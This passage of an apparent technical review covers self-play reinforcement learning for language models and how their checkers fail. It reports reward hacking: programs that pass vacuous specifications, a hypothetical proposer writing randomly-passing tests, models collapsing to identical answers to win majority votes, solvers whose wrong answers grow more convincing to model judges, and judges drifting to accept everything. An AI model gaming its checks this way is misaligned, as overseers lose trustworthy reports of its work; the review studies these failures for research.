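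Wilf and colleagues compared PSV with AlphaVerus, an earlier system that relies on prompting, and with rejection fine-tuning on the starting specifications alone. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt:

| Test set | AlphaVerus | Starting specifications only | PSV |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, held out | 6.5 | 11.0 | 25.3 |
| HumanEval, held out | 7.2 | 11.0 | 16.2 |
| Dafny2Verus, used as the starting set | 24.1 | 34.5 | 65.6 |
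| MBPP, used as the starting set | 6.5 | 3.8 | 36.8 |
| HumanEval, used as the starting set | 7.2 | 5.6 | 19.1 |

In the last three rows, the loop starts from the test problems themselves, without their solutions. The paper's largest claimed improvement, 9.6 times, comes from one of these rows, where the comparison model scored only 3.8. The held-out rows are better evidence of general improvement. On those, PSV scored 2.3 and 1.5 times as high as training on the starting specifications.

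Spreading 1,000 proposed specifications over five iterations instead of one also raised the score on Dafny2Verus, from 21.0% to 42.3%. Some of that gain may come from the solver's repeated attempts at earlier problems, since only the number of proposals was fixed. Even with a sound checker, more practice did not always carry over to other problems. Increasing the proposals per iteration from 4,000 to 32,000 raised held-out accuracy on MBPP from 21.8% to 32.0%, but accuracy on HumanEval barely changed, at 14.4% and 14.3%.

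Removing the proof check lowered scores the most. When the solver trained on all its attempts, right or wrong, its average over nine measures fell from 43.3 to 27.9. Its held-out accuracy on MBPP fell to 11.3%, about the same as with the starting specifications and no new tasks. Removing the difficulty labels lowered the average only to 40.9, while giving the proposer the same examples every time lowered it to 38.7. As in AZR, having varied tasks mattered more than targeting the right difficulty. The proposer was poor at matching the intended difficulty anyway, as the solver succeeded on 55% of attempts at tasks meant to be easy and 36% at those meant to be hard.

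### A valid proof of too little

A Verus proof shows only that a program meets its specification. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies a sorting specification that requires only that the output be in ascending order. If no input can meet the precondition, every program satisfies the specification.

In PSV, such a task does not strictly produce a false positive, because the specification is the whole task and the program meets it, but the solver learns little from it. A high solve rate marks many of these tasks as easy, but PSV deliberately requests easy tasks and trains on them too. The compilation check cannot identify them because it does not check for what the specification leaves out.

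The problem is more serious when a specification stands in for a request in ordinary language. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, rebuilt an existing pipeline that writes verified programs, using Claude Opus 4.7. The verifier accepted 99.1% of its programs for the HumanEval exercises, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs stated any postcondition. The pipeline's example prompt contained no postcondition either, so the model was not evading the check. The acceptance rate was therefore little evidence that the programs solved the exercises. In the researchers' own pipeline, which requires postconditions, between 11% and 15% of the verified Rust programs still failed hidden tests.

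Completely empty, or trivial, specifications may be a smaller problem than weak ones. In an analysis of failures during reinforcement learning on the verification language Dafny, *Re:Form* (2025) counted 60 weak specifications, 51 that could not be proved and only 4 trivial ones. A weak specification can look reasonable. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a search for the first position of a number in a sorted list, where a weak specification accepts any position containing the number instead of requiring the first.

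Of the six models evaluated on 581 such translation tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, writing a faithful specification for 77.8% of them. The open models managed 21.5–25.5%. A language model acting as judge missed 26% of the faults that the tests caught.

A model that sees a program while writing its specification may also copy the program's mistakes. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that models wrote while seeing incorrect code. Among those that wrongly let the code pass, more than half reproduced the code's error, including 82% for GPT-5.5. Sol-Ver risks the same problem with tests instead of proofs, since the code and its check can share a mistake.

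One easy remedy is to test the specification on outputs known to be wrong. A sorting specification, for example, should reject an empty list as the answer for `[2,1,3]`. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) used such negative tests on four programs with faulty specifications, and Claude Opus 4.5 then corrected all four. The wrong outputs have to come from a source other than the model's own reading of the task, or they may fail to test a requirement that the specification also omits.

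### A reached state as the answer

An agent working in a household simulator or a set of apps changes its environment, so the checker can inspect the resulting state directly. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli et al., 2026) has the proposer carry out a task before setting it. In one example, the proposer takes a plate from a cabinet, cools it in the fridge and puts it back. The system records the final state and resets the simulator. The solver then receives only the task description, and succeeds if its final state matches the recorded one.

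As in the repeat version of Alice and Bob's game, the proposer has shown that the goal can be reached, and nobody has to write a test for the goal. The proposer and solver start as copies of the same language model, train separately and take turns.

The match cannot be exact. In ALFWorld, a household simulator, and ScienceWorld, which simulates simple experiments, the checker ignores which of several identical objects the solver moved. In AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, it compares only the apps that the proposer changed and the task mentions, so a solver that completed the task but also deleted a file in another app would pass.

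The model's description can also fail to match the state, even though the environment records the state reliably. One AppWorld proposer described a subtask as creating a playlist and adding songs to it, but took the snapshot before adding any songs. The solver could earn credit for that subtask with an empty playlist.

Attempts at long tasks often all fail, and a pass-or-fail reward then gives no training signal because every attempt gets the same reward. Liu, Belli and colleagues therefore let the proposer record intermediate states as subtasks, and they give a failed attempt credit for the share of subtasks it reaches. If half of all failed attempts reach one subtask and half reach none, the chance that sixteen failed attempts all get the same reward is about 1 in 33,000.

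Their comparisons vary how the system makes tasks and how it checks them. The figures are success rates in per cent, for a 4-billion-parameter model on ScienceWorld and a 30-billion-parameter model on AppWorld:

| Training | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| Tasks written without acting, checked by vote | 4.8 | 29.5 |
| Tasks made by acting, checked by vote | 24.8 | 47.3 |
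| Tasks made by acting, checked by reached state | 24.7 | 45.8 |
| The same, with subtasks | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Human-written tasks | 49.6 | 62.7 |

The two voting versions use the most common final state among the solver's attempts as the answer. The paper attributes the rise from the second row to the fourth to grounding both the tasks and the check in interaction. But the third row, an adaptation of R-Zero, suggests that nearly all of the rise came from acting in the environment, since replacing the vote with a reached state made no clear difference. On ALFWorld, by contrast, the reached-state version scored 65.7 and the R-Zero adaptation scored 24.3, though on different test splits.

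Subtasks then added 14 to 19 points in all three environments. Adding them changed both the tasks and the rewards, so the experiment cannot separate those effects. On AppWorld, the full system kept improving to the end of training, while the version without subtasks levelled off after about 60 steps, even though both used the same external check.

### Repairing real software

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the tests that come with real software. The proposer selects a group of passing tests, then writes one patch that breaks the code and a second that removes or weakens the tests that would expose the bug. The solver receives the broken code and the second patch in reverse, which shows what behaviour the removed or weakened tests required. Before scoring a repair, the system restores the original test files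 so the solver cannot pass by editing them.

The system accepts a proposed bug only if the tests pass on the original code and some fail once the bug is in place. Undoing the change to any one file must also make at least one failing test pass, which shows that every changed file contributes to the bug. Failed repairs can become new tasks because they often contain the sort of mistake a programmer would make.

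This training raised the share of problems a 32-billion-parameter coding model solved by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real software problems. It also outperformed training on human-written problem descriptions and tests throughout the run. When simply told to insert a bug, the proposer tended to make trivial one-line changes, so the researchers told it to remove large pieces of code or restore old versions. Rewarding the proposer for the difficulty of its bugs made almost no difference.

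The proposer writes the script that runs the tests and the program that reads the results, but not the tests themselves. Wei and colleagues warn that a proposer that could also write the tests might include one that passes at random 20% of the time. The solve rate would then stay near the level that gives the proposer the highest reward, whatever the solver did, and the solver would learn nothing.

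Requiring the test to give the same result twice would not help, because the test could derive its "random" verdict from the text of the solver's code. Each solution would then get a consistent verdict unrelated to its quality. This argument is theoretical, and the researchers do not report that their proposer wrote such a test. But it shows why running code is not enough when the model writes both the task and the test, since the interpreter would execute a test like this without error.

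### Matching the checker to the domain

The best choice depends on what already exists outside the model. The costs below are for complete training runs with models of different sizes, so they show what each approach has required in practice, not the cost of the check alone.

| Domain and checker | How a wrong answer can pass | Who supplies the test | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a program's output: executor | Rarely, through nondeterminism | The interpreter computes the answer | About 60 hours on 4 A800 GPUs |
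| Functions described in words: model-written tests | The tests miss the error or share it | The model | Many extra samples to write and vote on tests |
| Programs with formal specifications: Verus | Only if the specification is too weak for its purpose | The proposer writes the specification | About 24 hours on 8 L40S GPUs |
| Repairing software: existing tests | The tests do not reach the error | Mostly human programmers | 512 H100 GPUs for 150 training steps |
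| Agents: reached state | The comparison ignores a side effect | The simulator records it, the proposer describes it | About 15–29 hours on 8 H100 GPUs |

Execution is the simplest choice when a program can compute the answer, as in output prediction. For software with a good test suite, the existing tests are valuable because people wrote them for another purpose. Formal proof suits code whose requirements are easy to state exactly, but it is the hardest option for the solver, which must produce a proof as well as a program. Lean can similarly check proofs of theorems.

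Checking the environment state an agent reaches works well for agent tasks, provided that someone has built an environment the system can reset and inspect. This can replace much manual work. Liu, Belli and colleagues cite five months of human effort to create AppWorld's data. If the model must write its own tests, the work of Guo and colleagues supports using a small hidden set of outside tests and a way to return to an earlier version.

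An executor may also depend on a tool that makes mistakes. *GeoX* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains models to answer questions about satellite images, such as how many ships are in a harbour. A program computes the reference answer by counting the objects that a separate image-segmentation model has found. If that model misses three ships, the program will return the wrong count every time, and a solver that counts correctly will lose reward. The loop still improved its two base models by 5.5 and 1.9 points on average, so an external checker can be useful even if it isn't sound.

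## Labelling answers by majority vote: R-Zero and related systems

Most mathematical word problems have none of these external checks, but a majority vote among a model's own answers can still provide a label. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a proposer and a solver entirely on such votes, without an executor or any human-written problems or answers. They released the system in August 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

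### One iteration of R-Zero

R-Zero starts with two copies of one base model, a proposer and a solver. It trains them in turn with GRPO, freezing one while it trains the other.

1. The proposer writes competition-style mathematics problems. Its instructions also ask for a final answer, but the loop never uses it.
2. The frozen solver attempts each problem ten times. Its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and the fraction of attempts that match it is the agreement share $\hat p$. The proposer's main reward is
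$$r_{\text{uncertainty}} = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$
3. The system subtracts a penalty for repetition. It compares the questions in a batch using BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share, and groups similar ones. Each question loses an amount equal to its group's share of the batch, so 32 near-copies in a batch of 128 would lose 0.25 each. The reward cannot fall below zero.
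4. After five training steps, the system freezes the proposer and has it write 8,000 questions. The solver answers each one ten times, and the task filter keeps those where between three and seven answers match the pseudo-label.
5. The solver trains on these questions for 15 steps. An attempt earns 1 if it matches the stored pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. The next iteration then begins with the updated solver.

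The proposer's main reward is 1 when five of the solver's ten answers agree, 0.2 when nine agree and 0 when all ten agree. Unlike the proposer's reward in AZR, it measures only how much those answers agree with one another.

### Results over three iterations

The project page for *R-Zero* gives an overall score that averages mathematics with three tests of general knowledge and reasoning:

| Starting model | Before | Untrained proposer | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
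|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.10 | 30.83 | 34.27 | 34.92 | 34.64 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 34.49 | 36.43 | 37.93 | 38.45 | 38.73 |

Most of the improvement came in the first iteration, which added 7.2 of the 4B model's 7.5 points and 3.4 of the 8B model's 4.2. The size of the 4B gain is uncertain because half of the first iteration's gain comes from MMLU-Pro, and the untrained model's reported scores on that test conflict. The project page lists 37.38, but one table in the conference paper lists 50.58. With the higher score, the first iteration would have added 3.9 points overall. The discrepancy does not affect the gain in mathematics, from 42.58 to 49.07 over three iterations.

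Huang and colleagues also trained the same models with Absolute Zero. R-Zero's average mathematics score was higher on all four models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. This shows that an ungrounded loop can compete with a grounded one in a short run. It does not show that a vote is a better checker than an interpreter, because R-Zero practised mathematics and Absolute Zero practised code.

### Longer runs and less accurate labels

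A fourth iteration lowered the 4B model's score. The table gives average scores in mathematics for three sizes of model, with 15 solver training steps in each iteration:

| Starting model | Before | Step 15 | Step 30 | Step 45 | Step 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 16.77 | 27.39 | 27.15 | 25.05 | 25.15 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.71 | 39.19 | 39.20 | 37.03 | 38.27 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | 46.52 |

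Larger models peaked later, but none kept improving. Scores fell only 0.9 to 2.6 points from their peaks, and every model stayed well above its starting score. Huang and colleagues call this a collapse, but the curves look more like a plateau with a mild decline.

The pseudo-labels became less accurate over the same period. The researchers sampled 200 questions after each of the first three iterations and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. The pseudo-labels matched those answers for 79%, then 69%, then 63% of the questions. Chance variation with 200 questions is about three percentage points either way, which is too little to explain the fall. The exact accuracy at each iteration is less certain. When Gemini supplied the reference answers for a sample of 500 questions, the 4B model's labels were right 71.0%, 56.2%, 48.8% and 42.2% of the time over four iterations.

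Harder questions explain at least part of the decline. The solver from the end of the first iteration agreed with GPT-4o on 59% of the first set of questions but only 47% of the third. Voting still helped on the third set, where 63% of the labels were right and no version of the solver scored above 50.5% on its own.

Inaccurate labels do not fully explain why the scores fell. The 0.6B model began to decline when about 71% of its labels were right, while the 4B model was still improving with about 49% right. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-generated data also makes a model's outputs less varied. Results were worse when one model, with a single set of weights, played both roles. Its mathematics score peaked at 47.31 after the first iteration and fell to 43.89 by the fourth, and its label accuracy dropped from 63.4% to 33.8%. The researchers suggest that a model is overconfident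 about questions it wrote.

### When the most common answer is wrong

Suppose a solver gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.40 and a particular wrong answer with probability 0.45, because it often makes the same mistake. The remaining 0.15 is spread over answers that rarely repeat.

The usual argument for voting assumes that each attempt is independently right with probability above one half. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the majority then becomes almost certain to be right as the number of votes grows. In this example, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. If ties are broken at random, the wrong answer wins about 57% of the time with 10 votes, 71% with 100 and 96% with 1,000.

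With few votes, the same correct attempt can earn a reward in one group and a penalty in another. In *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fixed one correct and one incorrect response to a mathematics problem, then drew 100 new sets of companion attempts for each. Training on majority-vote labels would have reinforced the same response with some companions and suppressed it with others. This reversal never occurred when they scored the responses against the true answer.

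The replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, shows where training on such rewards leads. If $p_a$ is the probability of answer $a$ and $r_a$ is its expected reward, then

$$\frac{dp_a}{dt} = p_a\,(r_a - \bar r), \qquad \bar r = \sum_b p_b\, r_b$$

An answer becomes more likely when its reward is above the average $\bar r$. This is the small-step version of the update rule that *PowerFlow* (2026) uses to prove that voting rewards drive a model towards the answer that was initially most likely.

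If the reward is the agreement share, then in a large group each answer's reward is simply its own probability. The average reward is about 0.40² + 0.45² = 0.3625, because the scattered answers contribute almost nothing. The right answer grows at a rate of 0.40 × (0.40 − 0.3625) = 0.015, and the wrong one at 0.45 × (0.45 − 0.3625) = 0.039. Both gain at the expense of the scattered answers, but the wrong one gains 2.6 times as fast. The initial rates under three kinds of reward are:

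| Reward | Right answer | Shared wrong answer | Scattered answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement share | +0.015 | +0.039 | −0.054 |
| Pseudo-label, when the wrong answer wins | −0.180 | +0.248 | −0.068 |
| Executor | +0.240 | −0.180 | −0.060 |

Under the agreement reward, the solver's accuracy on this question rises slightly, to about 0.41, then eventually falls to zero. It falls because the wrong answer's share has by then reached about 0.49, which pushes the average reward above what the right answer earns. With an executor, only the right answer would earn a reward, so its share would grow from the start.

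GRPO makes it harder for a minority answer to recover. *JURY-RL* (2026) points out that as agreement rises, the penalty for disagreeing grows and the reward for joining the majority shrinks. If nine of ten attempts agree, each of the nine gets an advantage of +0.33 and the tenth gets −3, even if the tenth is the only correct one.

### What a reward for 50% agreement selects

R-Zero's proposer earns most for questions that split the solver's votes. Consider questions on which the solver gives only two answers, one right and one wrong. With ten votes and no repetition penalty, the average reward and the chance of a correct label are:

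| Chance that an attempt is right | Proposer's average reward | Chance that the label is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 10% |

As the solver's chance of answering correctly falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the proposer's reward rises and the majority-vote label becomes less reliable, until it is right only half the time. Below 0.5, the label is usually wrong, but the proposer's reward is the same at 0.3 as at 0.7 because the votes split in the same proportions.

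Labels can be more reliable when the wrong answers are scattered. If half the attempts give the right answer and the other half all differ, the vote is nearly always right. The reward would be the same if many of the wrong attempts agreed on one answer, because it depends only on the size of the largest group.

Huang and colleagues justify the 50% target with an earlier theoretical result that the distance between the current solver and an optimal one is at least proportional to $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, which is largest at one half. But in R-Zero, $\hat p$ is the chance of matching the majority vote, because that is what earns the reward. The result therefore concerns how much the solver can still change to match the vote more often, which can be a lot even if the label is wrong.

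The proposer can also get the full reward for a question that is ambiguous rather than hard. The answer to "How many whole numbers are there between 1 and 10?" is 10 if the end points count and 8 if they do not. If the solver gives each answer five times, the proposer gets the full reward, just as it would for a difficult but clear problem that the solver gets right half the time. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) similarly objects that this reward measures only how confused the solver is. R-Zero's label accuracy may therefore have fallen partly because its questions became vaguer, as well as harder. The comparison with GPT-4o cannot separate the two causes, since GPT-4o also has to choose one reading of an ambiguous question.

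R-Zero's task filter removes questions with very low agreement, which Huang and colleagues regard as likely to be ambiguous or badly posed. It also removes questions with eight or more matching answers, even though their labels are the most reliable. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. Its system first trains the model on a small set of easy problems with known answers. It then accepts new labels when all attempts agree, has the model reconsider moderately uncertain ones, and leaves the most uncertain for later rounds.

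### Voting on arithmetic and running tests on code

*Self-Questioning Language Models*, by Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), appeared in the same month as *R-Zero*. The system gives one model a topic, such as algebra word problems, and has it act as both proposer and solver. For arithmetic and algebra, the solver answers each problem four times and earns a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the most common one. The proposer earns 1 unless all four answers agree or all four differ.

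Chen and colleagues use majority voting only where checking an answer is about as hard as finding it. In programming, running a test is easier than writing a solution, so the proposer also writes five unit tests, and the solver's reward is the fraction that its program passes. These tests have the same weakness as Sol-Ver's, because the model writes them itself.

The 3-billion-parameter Qwen models improved in all three areas:

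| Test | Before | Rewarded only for format | Full self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1% | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| Linear equations | 44.0% | 55.3% | 60.0% |
| Codeforces programming problems | 32.0% | Not applicable | 39.1% |

The format-only version rewarded the solver for formatting its answer correctly, whether or not the answer was right. This reward alone accounts for most of the gain on linear equations, where voting added fewer than five points, but for little of the gain in multiplication. The scores are each run's best on the test set within 100 steps, averaged over three runs, so a later decline would not appear in them. The results also do not show whether voting or unit tests work better, because the two were applied to different subjects.

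A majority vote can go wrong even in arithmetic. In one printed example, from step 20, the proposer asked for 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver worked out that 384 ÷ 104 is about 3.69, but kept only the 3 and answered 235 instead of about 235.69. If most attempts had dropped the decimals, the vote would have rewarded the error, whereas a calculator would have caught it. Chen and colleagues warn that their method cannot correct a mistake that the model makes consistently.

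### Early gains, then collapse

Two studies removed the proposer and trained on human-written problems, making the effect of voting easier to see. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with 32 attempts per problem and a new vote at every step. At first, the model improved about as fast as one trained on the true answers. At its peak, it scored roughly twice the starting model's score on held-out competition problems.

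On DAPO, a set of about 17,400 competition problems, the voting run's accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed while the training reward jumped. The model had begun to produce nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. This earns the full reward because identical answers always agree. Training on the true answers kept bringing gradual gains past this point.

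Here the solver came to give the same answer to every question, whereas in the voting example it settles on the wrong answer to only one. R-Zero did not degrade this far in its 60 steps, perhaps partly because it keeps each label fixed for 15 steps. Shafayat and colleagues found that fixing every label in advance, using votes from the starting model, made training much more stable and gave similar accuracy. Training only on the third of the problems with the highest agreement avoided collapse for three passes through the data and reached accuracy comparable to training on the full set with true answers.

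In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested how general the pattern is by comparing voting with four rewards based on the model's confidence, using a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the DAPO problems. All five rewards produced early gains followed by decline. Voting was one of the two slowest to degrade, but even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

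They attribute this to the rewards strengthening the model's existing preferences. They prove that if the leading answer to a question stays the same and each update makes it more likely, its probability converges to 1. Training therefore helps when the model's confidence tracks correctness and hurts when the model is confidently wrong. When they tested a confidence reward on 25 separate problems, training strengthened the model's initial preference on 22 and changed whether its main answer was correct on only three.

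Stability also depended on the number of problems. Over 600 steps, training stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. He et al. suggest that with a small set, the model can adjust to individual problems without changing its general behaviour. If so, a proposer that keeps supplying new questions would make collapse more likely, although these experiments did not include a proposer.

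### Why wrong labels can still help

He and colleagues also trained a model on 32 problems chosen so that nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers used as labels were right, yet the model's accuracy on two held-out competitions had improved.

Wilson (2026) offers an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. A model uses the same weights for every question, so at practical batch sizes a question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Errors in different labels mostly push the weights in unrelated directions and cancel out. In the five models measured, the combined update from voting was as similar to the update from true answers as two updates from true answers were to each other.

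This is the strongest evidence in favour of voting, and it limits what we can conclude from the replicator example, which treats one question in isolation. But the match holds only for individual steps, and Wilson found that training on true answers still gave better results in the end. The errors also cancel only if they are unrelated. A proposer that kept writing questions with the same trap or ambiguity could produce errors that add up.

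A wrong label also does less damage when the solver's answers are widely scattered. Suppose the most common answer is wrong but has only 10% of the votes, and the right answer has 5%. The other 85% of attempts are also wrong and correctly earn nothing, so only 15% of attempts receive the opposite of the reward they deserve, compared with 85% when the label is wrong in the earlier example. R-Zero's filter requires at least three matching answers out of ten, so any wrong label that passes it rewards a sizeable group of wrong attempts.

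### Training the model to question its own votes

*CoVerRL*, by Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), adds a second check to the vote. The model produces 32 answers to a problem, and the most common one becomes the draft label. The same model then acts as a verifier and examines up to eight of the solutions that reached this answer. The problem stays in training only if the verifier approves more than half of them.

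The verifier also learns from the votes, with solutions that reach the most common answer labelled correct and a solution that reaches the least common answer labelled incorrect. Many of these labels are wrong at first, but they are accurate enough for the verifier to improve, which makes the remaining labels more accurate. The system trains on equal numbers of examples labelled correct and incorrect. A related design without this balance ended up rejecting almost every solution.

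With CoVerRL, label accuracy for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 75% to 88% during training, while with voting alone it stayed around 70%. Discarding problems with low agreement helped only at first, because agreement rises on all problems as training goes on. On average across four benchmarks, CoVerRL beat voting alone by 2.7 to 3.8 points on first attempts for the three models tested, and by 4.7 to 5.9 points when the models had a chance to revise their first answer.

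The verifier remains ungrounded. By the end of training, it rejected about half of the wrong solutions and about 5% of the correct ones. *JURY-RL* instead adds an external check by requiring a formal proof of the answer that wins the vote.

Pan and colleagues trained on MATH, a set of human-written problems with definite answers. Their results therefore do not show whether the verifier could reject ambiguous questions, which a proposer may write when it is rewarded most for splitting the vote.

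## Scoring answers with a model as judge

Voting works only when separate answers can match. Ten good attempts at a resignation email that keeps a manager friendly will all differ, and unit tests and proof checkers can't rank them. For tasks like this, builders of self-play loops use a language model as judge. Some judges are reward models trained on pairs of answers ranked by preference, and they output a single number. Others are general-purpose models given written marking instructions. In some loops, the solver marks its own work.

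The judge's score replaces the executor's 1 or 0. Different answers usually get slightly different scores, so a group of attempts rarely ties and almost every task produces a training signal. That signal can be mostly noise, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group has two answers scored 0.80 and 0.82, they get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 0.10 and 0.90.

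### Language Self-Play

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* presented an early design of this kind in September 2025. One model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, plays both roles, and a separate reward model scores the answers. If $V(q)$ is the average score of the solver's answers to task $q$, and $\bar V$ is the average over all tasks in the batch, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{solver}} = R(q,a) - V(q), \qquad A_{\text{proposer}} = \bar V - V(q)$$

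The proposer therefore gains from tasks on which the solver scores badly.

In some runs, this contest degenerated into nonsense. With an older reward model from OpenAssistant, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whatever the request. The researchers then added a second score to both roles' rewards. To produce this score, a frozen copy of the starting model rates each exchange on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the request is clear and whether the response is well organised. They report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

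None of the seven criteria measures whether the response is true. After 1,000 iterations, the proposer generated a request for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on the air in one scuba tank. The solver's answer was neatly organized under headings, but it gave the pressure at that depth as about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, when it is actually about 11 times.

The researchers tested the trained model on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, using GPT-4o to compare its answers with the starting model's. Against itself, the starting model would win a third of comparisons, with the rest split between ties and losses. The model trained by self-play won 40.6%, close to the 40.9% for a model trained on human-written requests. Adding self-play after that training raised the win rate to 43.1%. The researchers acknowledge that the reward model's judgement limits how far the solver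 can improve.

### More convincing, no more accurate

A preference test like AlpacaEval cannot show whether answers have become better or only more pleasing. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) separated the two by having a judge score responses to problems with known correct answers, which were hidden from the judge. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, so the experiment had no proposer. The main model was Qwen3-4B.

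In each of two rounds, the model answered 128 training questions four times each. The same model judged each answer, accepting or rejecting it after reading the question, the final answer and a short explanation. Training used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) on pairs of accepted and rejected answers, which makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

On 1,319 held-out questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs. Accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. If $a$ is the solver's accuracy, $t$ the share of right answers that the judge accepts and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts, the pass rate is

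$$p = a\,t + (1-a)\,f$$

Before training, 20.9% of answers were right. The judge accepted 96.4% of the right answers and 65.1% of the wrong ones, so its overall acceptance rate was 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716. Training barely changed the share of right answers or the rate at which the judge accepted them, but it raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers to about 91%.

Changes in the answers also raised $f$, which went from 0.65 to 0.89 on a sample of 128 questions even when Zhou kept the starting model as a fixed judge. The wrong answers that passed were shorter than before and cleanly laid out, but had arithmetic errors. A control run that rewarded the true answer instead showed no such inflation, and accuracy rose by about three points.

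Other judges accepted more of the wrong answers too, although the solver had never trained against them:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the solver's own model | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

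Training the solver against judges from all three families at once raised the share of wrong answers that passed all three judges from 41% to 73%.

### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring had little effect, and it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing reduced that to 1.2%, even though it could still see the solver's answer. After writing its own answer, the judge can accept a wrong one only if it made the same mistake. Qwen3-4B solves about 93% of these problems when it can reason freely, so if its answer is independent of the solver's, it should accept at most about 7% of the wrong ones. The much higher rate under the first instruction suggests that the solver's answer influenced the judge's.

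This repair depends on an unusual gap in ability between solver and judge. Both were the same model, but Zhou had turned off the solver's reasoning and made it return a short structured answer to hold its accuracy near 20%, while the judge in the repaired version could reason. In a self-play loop whose proposer sets problems at the edge of the model's ability, the judge would often fail on them too. In a programming experiment without training, having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced the inflation for an 8-billion-parameter judge but increased it for a 1.7-billion-parameter one, whose solutions were mostly wrong.

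Accuracy also limits the size of the gap. Since $f$ cannot exceed 1, the pass rate can exceed accuracy by at most $1-a$. When the solver could reason at length and got 84% right, the gap after training was only 8.6 points. However, accuracy can be low even without artificial limits on reasoning. On recent LiveCodeBench problems, Qwen3-1.7B reasoned normally and solved 30%, and as judge it accepted 45% of its wrong programs before any training. Inflation also doesn't always occur. With a Gemma model as both solver and judge, it appeared in only three of five runs.

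Using independent solving as the training reward prevented the inflation, but accuracy stayed flat. The method also needs a final answer to compare, which an email or an essay does not have. It therefore works only on tasks where a majority vote was already possible, rather than the open-ended tasks that made a judge necessary.

In *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried a remedy that does not need a comparable answer. Their system, COSE, uses one model to propose, solve and judge, and gives less weight to updates when the judge's token probabilities are spread out. They acknowledge that this does not catch mistakes the judge makes confidently.

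Their results also show why the grading method matters. A 0.6-billion-parameter model's average on general reasoning, graded by GPT-4.1-nano, rose from 46.6 to 86.5. Its average on programming problems, graded by running tests, rose from 44.1 to 48.3. The subjects differ, but the general reasoning average includes a rise from 18 to 71.6 on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall. A loop with no outside source of facts is unlikely to have taught such a small model that much trivia, especially since the proposer's instructions ruled trivia out. Changes in how the model formatted its answers, or errors by the grader, probably account for much of the gain.

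### When the judge softens

In COSE, the solver and judge share weights, so updating the solver also changes the judge. The average reward can therefore rise because the judge has become more lenient, even if the solver has not improved. Suppose half the solver's answers are good, and the judge accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. By the pass-rate formula, the average reward is 0.60. If the solver improves until 75% of its answers are good, the reward rises to 0.75. The reward also rises to 0.75 if the solver does not improve but the judge starts accepting 60% of bad answers, so the training curve looks the same in both cases.

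In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) call the end point of this softening "always-yes collapse". They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on requests with several requirements, such as using exactly three bullet points and avoiding a certain word. A language model had turned each request into a checklist, and the judge marked each item yes or no. The reward increased with the share of items passed. As in Zhou's experiment, the requests came from a dataset. Fixed rules could check every requirement, but the researchers used those rules only for evaluation.

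They give two reasons why a model that judges its own answers tends to become more lenient. It is most likely to overrate the answers it produces most readily, and the reward does not favour better answers over more lenient marking. Once the judge accepts nearly every answer, the training signal disappears.

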